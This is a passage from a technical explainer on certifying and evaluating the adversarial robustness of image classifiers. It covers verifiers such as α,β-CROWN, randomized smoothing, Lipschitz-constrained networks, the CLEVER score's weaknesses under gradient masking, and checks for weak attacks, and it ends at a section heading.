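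Branch-and-bound gives a tighter bound by splitting the problem into cases. If h2 is active, its formula has no kink, and the lowest margin is 1.1 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.06. If h2 is inactive, the margin is at least 0.2. One of these cases must hold, so the margin is at least 0.06, which here is the exact minimum.

| Method at budget 0.12 | Lower bound on the margin |
| --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.14 |
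| Linear bounds, slope 1 for h1 | −0.01 |
| Linear bounds, best slope for h1 | 0.002 |
| Linear bounds after splitting on h2 | 0.06 |

α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, works much like this on a far larger scale. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which it tunes by gradient ascent. It then splits unstable neurons into active and inactive cases, and a second set of adjustable numbers, β, lets the bounds for each case use the fact that the neuron is in that state. It drops a case once the lower bound is positive and splits it again otherwise. Since each split can double the number of cases, the exponential cost of exact verification hasn't gone away, but good bounds close most cases early and a graphics card can process many of them together.

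### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Its developers had just added a step that discards parts of a case already known to be safe, and they say this more than halved the running time on one family of control problems.

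It won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers had produced it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. α,β-CROWN ran on a cloud machine with one 24 GB graphics card, and its results on some of the image classifiers were:

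| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

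The first two rows are the best guide to what a builder can expect. They show that verifiers can now handle networks of a few million parameters and about 20 layers, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The success rates would be higher if the benchmark's designers hadn't left out images that simple linear bounds could prove. The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks because, although some of its 18 problems allowed changes to all 150,528 input values, others allowed a change to only one pixel.

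Transformers are much harder to verify. The two in the table have only two or three layers, and the perturbation budget was 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, so the benchmark could hardly expose a tool that wrongly reported proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

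The traffic-sign networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, which makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign problems safe, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find. SuperSimple, a basic tool that combines PGD with linear bounds, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 but also gave one wrong answer on this benchmark, its only one in the main track.

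Ladner and colleagues also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The networks were trained with interval bounds in the loss to make them easier to verify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 test images on each network. Perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
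| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the better CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, while the leading network on RobustBench has an unproven robust accuracy of 73.71%. The timeouts also make it hard to rank networks. In the first two rows, the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

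### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its usual form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The builder starts with any classifier f and makes a new classifier g from it. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. If f gives class c on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no ℓ2 change smaller than the following radius alters g's answer:

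```
certified radius  =  σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

When an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Since p is 0.9, f classifies 10% of the original cloud as something other than c. The attacker needs the smallest change when all of those errors lie behind a flat boundary directly ahead. A tenth of a Gaussian lies more than 1.28 standard deviations from the centre in any given direction, so the boundary is 1.28σ away. When the centre of the cloud reaches it, half the copies are on the wrong side and c loses its majority. For any other arrangement of the errors, the attacker must move the image at least as far.

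Ford and colleagues use the same formula for the distance to the nearest error, with the error rate μ equal to 1 − p. It is only an estimate for the original classifier f, but it is a guarantee for the smoothed one, however irregular f is. The method uses only f's predictions, so masked gradients don't affect it, and it works for networks too large for any exact verifier. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images for ℓ2 changes below 0.5.

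Nobody can compute p exactly, so the tester estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. If f returns c on 90 of 100 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.775, which gives a radius of 0.19. If f returns c on 9,000 of 10,000 copies, the radius is 0.31. Even if f returns c on all of 100,000 copies, the radius is only about 0.95. Because the lower limit is not certain to hold, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance.

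The certificate also applies only to g. The original f may have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.001 from the image even when the certificate for g is correct. A builder who certifies g but deploys f, to avoid running the network thousands of times per image, has no guarantee. The radius is also weak in other norms. An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an unchanged prediction only for ℓ∞ changes of up to about 1.5/255.

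### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A builder can also design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known from the start. The product of the layers' constants, which is far too high a bound for an ordinary network, then becomes useful. As Luo and colleagues explain, a layer with an orthogonal weight matrix preserves all distances, so its ℓ2 constant is exactly 1, and ReLU's constant is also 1. A network made only of these layers has a constant of at most 1, however deep it is.

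A network can be built so that its logit vector never changes by more than its input does, measured in ℓ2 distance. The difference between any two logits then changes by at most √2 per unit of input change, so the certified radius is the margin between the top two logits divided by √2. A margin of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.35. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network and no sampling, and the guarantee holds for the network itself rather than a smoothed version of it.

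Training would normally spoil the orthogonality, so the layer computes its matrix from other numbers that training can adjust freely. One method, the Cayley transform, starts with any square matrix W and subtracts its transpose to get B. The layer then uses

```
(I + ½B) · (I − ½B)⁻¹
```

which is always orthogonal. Here I is the identity matrix.

Such a network can't magnify small differences between images, so it can have a large margin only where images of different classes are far apart. This makes high accuracy harder to reach. Overestimating the constants can also make the certified radius much smaller than it needs to be. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work had given the sigmoid function a constant of 1, when the correct value is ¼. The certificate remains valid with the higher value, but in a network with five sigmoid layers its radius would be 1,024 times smaller.

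### How far attacks miss the true minimum

Exact verification also lets researchers check attacks against the right answer. Carlini and colleagues did this for the CW attack on a network with only 72 hidden neurons, which classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They used ten images and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, giving 90 cases. They also tested an adversarially trained version of the network.

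| Network | Cases Reluplex finished | Average ℓ∞ distance found by CW | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

The true minimum was about 12% smaller than the CW distance on average for both networks, but in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. The gradient at the original image had led the attack to a more distant adversarial example instead of the nearest one. Starting from random points nearby didn't help much, but starting with a small step towards the nearest example did. The averages leave out the cases that Reluplex couldn't finish, which were more than half for the ordinary network, so the typical error could be larger or smaller.

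The same experiment supports adversarial training, which raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165 on the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks. This gain holds against every possible attack, though only for these images and this tiny network. In seven of the cases, adversarial training made the minimum smaller.

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact robust accuracy on the full MNIST test set. They used four networks of the same design, each trained to be provable at a different ℓ∞ budget:

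| Budget | Robust accuracy according to PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right at the smallest budget and almost ten percentage points too high at the largest. PGD tended to miss adversarial examples when the nearest one was only just within the budget, because few starting points then lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

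Masking causes much larger errors than these in defences such as thermometer encoding. An attack that comes within 12% of the minimum on an ordinary network may find no adversarial example on a masked one.

### When the proof is too weak

A lower bound can be valid and still far too low, which makes a robust network look fragile. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares certified lower bounds with the distances that PGD found on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the PGD distances. PGD could have missed smaller adversarial changes, which would explain part of that gap, but Tjeng and colleagues found that even the best certified ℓ∞ bound was less than half the exact minimum on small networks. Since the CW attack was only about 12% off the exact minimum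 on a similar task, loose proofs probably account for most of the gap on networks like these.

There are two ways to get tighter bounds. One is to train the network so that it is easier to bound tightly. In the 2019 comparison, the gap was below 1.5 for networks trained this way. The other is to give a complete verifier more computation, which improves its bounds until they are exact.

Small changes to a finished network can also make it easier to verify. In the 500-ReLU network above, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the proven robust accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The number of adversarial examples they found hardly changed, so most of the gain came from fewer timeouts. Changes can also make a network harder to verify. One VNN-COMP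 benchmark uses networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in it, but another tool, Bright, solved only 68%. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from how the network is written or which verifier is used, as well as from a lack of robustness.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Proofs usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which they round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A network that adds up thousands of products can give slightly different outputs depending on the hardware and the order of the additions.

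In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used floating-point error to find adversarial examples on a trained network within budgets that a complete verifier had declared safe. They also used it to construct networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

A verifier can allow for rounding error by rounding every bound outwards, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, is sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity object in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that such a range contains the output of the network in exact arithmetic, which may differ from the output of the deployed network. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and change their behaviour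 accordingly, and these misled every verifier they tested.

Those networks were deliberately built to fool verifiers, so the result matters most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted source. People checking networks they built themselves can guard against ordinary rounding error by requiring a proven margin clearly above zero. They can also run the verified network on fixed software and hardware, although a proof about real numbers still wouldn't cover the program itself.

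The competition's organisers have also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a network safe while another found a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the altered input had to stay strictly within the limits, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still got its points, but the result didn't count against a tool that had reported a proof.

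Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. In the long term, the organisers plan to require each tool to produce a proof with its answer, as some research tools already do, so that a separate program can check the answer.

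## Does gradient masking fool the estimates too, and does BPDA repair them?

Putting a staircase function in front of the network can't invalidate a robustness proof, but it can mislead CLEVER, which only samples gradients. Almost all of those gradients would be zero, so CLEVER would overestimate robustness. Goodfellow published this objection in 2018, soon after CLEVER appeared, and CLEVER's designers replied that BPDA removes the problem.

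### Goodfellow's objection

Part of the objection applies even without masking. CLEVER estimates the local Lipschitz constant L from a sample, so it may underestimate L and give too high a score. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Huang and colleagues agree, and say that the method has a soundness problem because it finds only a statistical approximation of the lower bound. This point is hardly disputed, since CLEVER's designers always called the score an estimate. Goodfellow's masking example is meant to show that the error can be enormous, rather than the usual few per cent that might be acceptable in practice.

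Take an ordinary undefended network g and put a staircase in front of it, so that the deployed classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)) with

```
h(x)  =  ceil(c·x) / c
```

Here "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number, and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With c = 255, the steps match the brightness levels of an ordinary image file. The staircase then leaves every stored image unchanged, so any adversarial example against g that is stored as an image file also fools f. But the slope of f would be zero at CLEVER's random points, so CLEVER would score f as a constant function, whose output no attacker can change.

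In this extreme case, dividing the margin by a slope of zero gives infinity, so the score equals its cap, the radius R of the sampled ball. Weng and colleagues used R = 5, and their undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average score of 0.072, so a careful user would notice if every image and target class scored exactly 5. Many results from the older slope method they tested exceeded this cap, and they took its very high values as evidence that the method didn't work.

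Partial masking would be harder to spot. Suppose the input affects the output by two routes, one of which passes through a staircase function. The margin is 1.2, the staircase route has an average slope of 6 that doesn't appear in the gradients, and the other route has a slope of 2. An attacker who uses both routes needs a change of about 1.2/8 = 0.15. CLEVER measures only the slope of 2 and returns 1.2/2 = 0.6, which looks like an ordinary score. The bounded-ReLU network may be a real example, since its scores on MNIST were higher than the distances found by the CW attack.

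### Replacing the jumps with ramps

CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. Goodfellow anticipated this objection and replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step, the function is continuous, with slope 1/δ on the ramps and zero elsewhere. As δ shrinks, the chance that any point in a fixed-size sample lands on a ramp goes to zero.

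The argument is correct, but the ramps have to be extraordinarily narrow. Goodfellow's drawing has a single input, for which a random point has zero slope with probability 1 − δ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and the gradient is zero only if all of them are on flat parts of their staircases at once. With 512,000 sample points, the numbers are:

```
single inputs drawn            3,072 × 512,000  ≈  1.57 billion
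expected to land on a ramp     1.57 billion × δ
this equals 1 when             δ  ≈  6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰
```

This treats each input's position within its step as random, which is reasonable because points in a ball of radius 5 spread over dozens of steps. Even at that δ, the chance of seeing no slope at all is only about 37%. For a 99% chance, δ has to be about 6 × 10⁻¹².

Goodfellow drew ramps one fifth as wide as a step. At that width about 614 of the 3,072 inputs lie on ramps at any random point, and the chance that none do is about 10⁻²⁹⁸. CLEVER would see plenty of slope, and in ℓ2 it would see too much. Write s for the slope of g with respect to one input:

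```
contribution of this input to the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient
  without the staircase      s²
  with ramps                 (s/δ)²  with probability δ,  otherwise 0
  average with ramps         δ · s²/δ²  =  s²/δ
```

The squared norm grows by a factor of 1/δ, so the norm grows by a factor of about 1/√δ, which is 2.2 for δ = 1/5. A score of 0.15 for g would become about 0.07 for f. That score would be too low, because f is about as robust as g on stored images. This is the opposite of the error Goodfellow described. For an ℓ∞ attacker, CLEVER uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Each input's average contribution to that norm is δ × s/δ = s, the same as without the staircase, so the ℓ∞ score would hardly change.

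Narrower ramps make the ℓ2 score too low by an even larger factor. With δ = 10⁻⁵, most sample points have no coordinates on a ramp, but a batch of 1,024 points contains about 31 coordinates that are, each with its slope multiplied by 100,000. If all the slopes of g are the same size, one such coordinate makes the gradient norm about 1,800 times that of g, so the score is about 1,800 times too low. The score becomes R only when the ramps are so narrow that the sample misses them all.

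So these ramps are unlikely to fool CLEVER without anyone noticing. But they show that no fixed number of samples is enough for every Lipschitz continuous network, which is what Goodfellow set out to prove.

### Finite precision and silent failure

Goodfellow also argued that the mathematical condition can never hold on a real computer, because rounding makes the output of any non-constant function move in tiny jumps. For example, with 255 steps, a ramp with δ = 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² wide, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Most such ramps would contain no 32-bit number, so the software would treat them as jumps.

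But tiny jumps in the output don't by themselves make the computed gradient zero. Backpropagation calculates each layer's slope from a formula, not by comparing outputs at neighbouring points. For y = 3x it returns a slope of 3, even though the computer can store only some values of y.

Goodfellow's other numerical example, a sigmoid neuron, is more serious. The neuron maps its input z to an output s between 0 and 1, and its slope is s(1 − s). At z = 20 the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in 32-bit arithmetic s rounds to exactly 1, so the formula gives exactly 0. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) had already reported this problem in a defence that pushes a network's neurons into saturation, the flat part of the sigmoid. The gradients were either exactly zero or numerically unstable, and attacks failed because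 of the limits of the arithmetic. Brendel and Bethge noted that other attacks may still succeed, including those that use no gradients.

Goodfellow accepted that a user who knows what is destroying the gradients may be able to get a reasonable estimate, for example by removing the staircase. But a user can't tell from a good CLEVER score whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

### The designers' reply

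Weng and colleagues replied in the paper that introduced the second-order score, writing that BPDA lets users "safely" eliminate Goodfellow's concerns. They intend CLEVER for network designers, who have full access to the model and know how it processes its input, so they can handle each common kind of masking appropriately.

Defensive distillation masks gradients by saturating the softmax, and CLEVER avoids this by using the logits. Weng and colleagues conclude that saturated sigmoid units don't affect the score. That is true of a sigmoid or softmax at the output, but Goodfellow wrote about sigmoid units inside the network, and Brendel and Bethge studied networks with saturated activations. The network computes its logits from the outputs of these units, so if the gradient vanishes there, the gradient of the logits vanishes too.

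Some defences distort the slopes only in a small region around each image. For these, Weng and colleagues rely on random sampling, because most of the sampled points fall outside that region. This is reasonable for a local distortion, although the score then depends on slopes some distance from the image. It doesn't help with a staircase function, which is flat nearly everywhere.

Weng and colleagues took Goodfellow's numerical concerns to be about black-box attacks, where the attacker has to estimate slopes by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. (They write that a staircase makes this estimate infinite, but it is zero if the output doesn't change.) CLEVER uses backpropagation, so they argue that it gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails". But backpropagation through a staircase fails because the correct derivative of the rounding is zero. Full access to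 the model doesn't change that derivative, so this part of their reply depends on BPDA.

To combine CLEVER with BPDA, the tester changes how each sample is taken:

1. Draw a random point x from the ball around the image, as before.
2. Run the real input processing to get h(x).
3. Compute the gradient of the bare network's margin at h(x), and use its norm as the sample.

The rest of the method stays the same. Replacing the derivative of h with 1 removes the staircase when computing slopes, which is the remedy Goodfellow suggested. The two sides therefore agree on how to handle a staircase the user knows about, but disagree on whether users will know about the masking in their own networks. Weng and colleagues don't offer a way to detect it.

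BPDA needs a specific component to replace and a good substitute for it. A JPEG step is easy to identify because a designer added it deliberately. But training can also mask gradients by saturating neurons, and a saturated neuron looks like any other in the code. The substitute used here is the identity function, which was a poor choice for ME-Net's reconstruction step.

A bad stand-in also does more harm in a CLEVER score than in an attack. The tester can run every adversarial example an attack finds through the deployed classifier, but can't check a CLEVER score this way. If the stand-in's slopes are too gentle, the score is too high, and the tester can't tell from the calculation.

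### The test on DenseNet-121

Weng and colleagues tested the method on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier with 121 layers. They chose 100 validation images at random and skipped those that the network misclassified. One kind of input processing reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower five bits to zero, which is a staircase with eight levels. The other was JPEG compression at 75% quality. They used 200 batches of 1,024 samples for each score, and applied BPDA whenever there was input processing. The average ℓ2 results were:

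| Target class | CLEVER, no processing | CLEVER, 3-bit input | CLEVER, JPEG | Distance found by CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

They concluded that the processing doesn't make the network intrinsically more robust, because the scores didn't noticeably increase. BPDA gives gradients similar to those of the original network, so they expected similar scores.

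The conclusion is probably right, because input transformations such as JPEG compression had not stopped Athalye and colleagues' attack. The experiment also shows that, for a staircase, CLEVER with BPDA returns ordinary-looking scores instead of the cap R.

The table doesn't show that those scores are correct, however. Weng and colleagues give only one CW distance for each target class and don't report separate distances for the networks with 3-bit or JPEG input. An attack on those two classifiers might have found adversarial examples at distances smaller than the scores, which would have proved the scores wrong. The table also has no scores without BPDA for the same classifiers, so it doesn't show how much error the masking would have caused in the original method's scores.

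The scores fell by between 19% and 28%, which Weng and colleagues don't discuss. The processing damages the image, so the network may have had a smaller margin to begin with, or steeper slopes near the damaged images. The processing may also have made the deployed classifier easier to fool. We can't tell from the scores, because with BPDA they depend on the slopes of the bare network, not those of the deployed classifier.

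### The bare network and the deployed classifier

The two can be far apart, for example in a classifier with one input. Suppose h rounds down to a multiple of 0.125, which is nearly the same as the 3-bit reduction, and the bare network's margin is its input minus 0.40.

```
image                                       x = 0.51
after rounding down                         h(x) = 0.5
margin of the deployed classifier           0.5 − 0.40 = 0.10
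slope according to BPDA                     1
CLEVER score with BPDA                      0.10 / 1 = 0.10

after a change of just over 0.01            x is just below 0.50
after rounding down                         h(x) = 0.375
margin of the deployed classifier           0.375 − 0.40 = −0.025
```

The score is 0.10, but a change of just over 0.01 flips the answer. The score describes a network that moves smoothly away from 0.5, while the deployed classifier drops a whole step at once. Sampling error doesn't contribute to the gap, since every sampled slope is exactly 1.

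The error depends on where the image lies within its step. Any x from 0.5 up to 0.625 rounds to 0.5 and gets a score of 0.10, but the answer flips when x falls below 0.5. The score is therefore too high across the first 80% of the step, where x is below 0.6. At x = 0.62 the attacker needs a change of slightly more than 0.12, so the score is a valid lower bound there.

Having thousands of pixels can soften this problem, because they are all at different places within their steps. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network is equally sensitive to all 3,072 inputs, and that without rounding an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 0.2, which moves every input by 0.0036. With rounding, most inputs stay on the same step after such a move, but about 89 of them cross an edge, and each of those jumps by 0.125:

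```
total movement without rounding     3,072 × 0.0036   ≈  11.1
inputs that cross an edge           3,072 × 0.0036 / 0.125   ≈  89
total movement with rounding        89 × 0.125   ≈  11.1
```

The margin falls by the same amount either way. For an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, the many small staircases add up to roughly a straight slope, so CLEVER with BPDA gives about the right estimate.

In ℓ2, though, the attacker can make a much smaller change by leaving the other 2,983 inputs alone. The 89 inputs near an edge need to move by only 0.0018 on average, and moving just those gives an ℓ2 change of about 0.02. The score would still be about 0.2, ten times too high. If the attacker has to use whole brightness levels, each of the 89 inputs moves by 1/255 and the total ℓ2 change is about 0.037, still less than a fifth of the score. Real networks aren't equally sensitive to every input, so these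 figures are only a rough guide. But the scores for DenseNet-121 are ℓ2 scores, and coarse rounding helps an attacker most in ℓ2.

BPDA assumes that h(x) is close to x, but this is hardly true of 3-bit rounding at the scale of the scores. If the lower five bits of each value are evenly distributed, setting them to zero changes an ImageNet picture by about 27 in ℓ2, while the scores with 3-bit input are between 0.10 and 0.35.

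Finer rounding causes less trouble in ℓ∞. Rounding can increase the change in any input by at most one step, so a builder can take a valid ℓ∞ bound for the bare network at h(x) and subtract the step width. With 255 steps, this lowers the bound by about 0.004. In the one-input example, the step is 0.125 and the bare network's safe distance is only 0.10, so the subtraction leaves no guaranteed safe distance. The subtraction also requires a valid bound, and CLEVER supplies only an estimate.

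### CLEVER against exact Lipschitz constants

Even without gradient masking, CLEVER can be no more accurate than its estimate of L. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* checked this estimate on networks small enough to calculate L exactly. It introduced LipMIP, a method that extends mixed-integer programming from a network's outputs to its gradients. The paper ran CLEVER with 500 batches of 1,024 samples, as in the original experiments. For comparison, it also estimated L as the largest gradient norm among 1,000 random points, without fitting a curve. The table shows the average errors in L.

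| Networks and region | Attacker's norm | Largest of 1,000 samples | CLEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST ones against sevens, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ | −42% | −37% |
| MNIST ones against sevens, radius 0.1 | ℓ1 | −44% | −38% |
| MNIST ones against sevens, radius 0.2 | ℓ1 | −35% | −27% |
| Untrained, 16 inputs, whole input range | ℓ1 | −30% | −13% |
| Artificial data, 10 inputs, whole input range | ℓ∞ | −33% | +28% |

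When the estimate of L is 37% too low, the estimated safe distance is about 59% too high. The MNIST networks had only 60 hidden neurons and no defence, so CLEVER can overestimate robustness considerably even without masking. CLEVER used 512 times as many samples as the simple method and fitted a curve to them, but its error on these networks was only five to eight percentage points lower.

On the artificial data, the estimate of L was 28% too high, which makes the estimated safe distance about 22% too low. No sample can exceed the true maximum, so the overestimate must come from the fitted curve.

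The fit can also go badly wrong. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* tracked L during the training of a network with one input and 3,000 hidden neurons, comparing CLEVER with a method that encloses the true constant in an interval and allows for every rounding error. CLEVER was usually very accurate, with an average error of about −1%. After the 251st pass through the training data, however, it estimated L at about 127, although all its other estimates were below 4. The interval method showed that the true constant at that point was about 2.446, so the jump was an estimation error and not a result of randomness in training. A safe distance based on the false value would have been about 52 times too low.

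A user can check for this kind of error without an exact method by comparing the fitted L with the largest slope in the sample. A fitted value of 127 is obviously suspect when no sampled slope exceeds 2.446. The comparison doesn't help when the sample misses the steepest region, because both numbers are then too low.

Accuracy also depends on how much the slopes vary within the ball. In another test in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, CLEVER's error on an MNIST network was less than 0.0001%, even though the network had 784 inputs. The radius was 0.001, and a ball that small may lie inside a single linear region of the network, where every sample has the right slope.

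Exact methods also have numerical problems. The same researchers deliberately chose a difficult case, a region only 10⁻⁷ in radius around a point where two kinks meet. Floating-point errors made LipMIP's answer 87% too low, while CLEVER's was 13% too low. LipMIP agreed with the validated method once the region was large enough.

These comparisons mostly cover ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because LipMIP can't compute the ℓ2 constant, but most of the original CLEVER experiments used ℓ2. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) describes an exact method for any ℓp norm, which took 79 seconds to find the ℓ2 constant of a network with 10 inputs and 90 hidden neurons. The paper classifies CLEVER as a heuristic but doesn't measure its error.

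Another check compares the score with the true minimum distortion. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which shares several authors with the CLEVER papers, reports that the score was close to the minimum found by Reluplex, though the score doesn't provide a certificate. A score can be close to the minimum even if the estimate of L is inaccurate, because the safe distance computed from the exact L is usually below the true minimum, and underestimating L raises it. These two errors may partly cancel on ordinary networks, but a builder can't count on this for a network with masked gradients, where the estimate of L may be far too low.

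A better algorithm is also unlikely to remove the problem for every network. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* proves its hardness result by relating L to the size of the largest independent set in a graph (the largest group of points with no direct links between them), which is known to be extremely hard to approximate. The theorem assumes that a standard logic problem takes exponential time, and it applies to deterministic algorithms for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants, whereas CLEVER samples at random. It also concerns the worst possible networks, so a fast estimate may still work well on typical ones. But a network that masks gradients isn't typical, so good results on undefended networks are weak evidence that an estimate will work on it.

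## When an attack fails, is the model robust or the attack weak?

CLEVER can be badly wrong on a network that masks its gradients, so a builder who can't prove robustness has to rely on attacks. When the attacks fail, the builder must decide whether to believe the result. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and the attacks behind it to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in it, without disproving the theorem. Zimmermann and colleagues think a critic should likewise be able to reject a robustness claim by showing that the attacks were too weak, without breaking the defence. The defence may still be robust, but its designers have given no good reason to think so.

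### Five warning signs

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspicious, because none of them should occur if the attack is working properly:

1. A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one such as PGD. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, so the extra information, mainly the gradients, must be misleading.
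3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
4. Random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
5. A much larger budget hardly helps the attack. Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one, along with many more.

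The staircase classifier produces three of these results. At x = 0.42, a PGD attack that starts from the image itself never moves, so it fails at every budget, even an unlimited one. But with a budget of 0.2, 1 in 20 random changes takes x past 0.6 and changes the classifier's prediction.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* ran most of these checks on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the accuracy of five of them:

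| Training method | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| A stronger version by Gowal and others | 65.0% | 37.0% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |

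Doubling the budget sharply reduces the accuracy of the first two networks but barely affects Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. The AutoAttack results confirm the suspicion that the attack was weak, since PGD had missed adversarial examples on about 30% of the images.

The last network, whose training limited the size of each weight update, is harder to judge. Its accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows and reaches zero when the budget is unlimited. FGSM and a gradient-free attack are both much less effective than PGD, as they should be. None of these checks reveals a problem, yet PGD overestimates the network's robust accuracy by 11.5 percentage points.

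### A defence that passes every check

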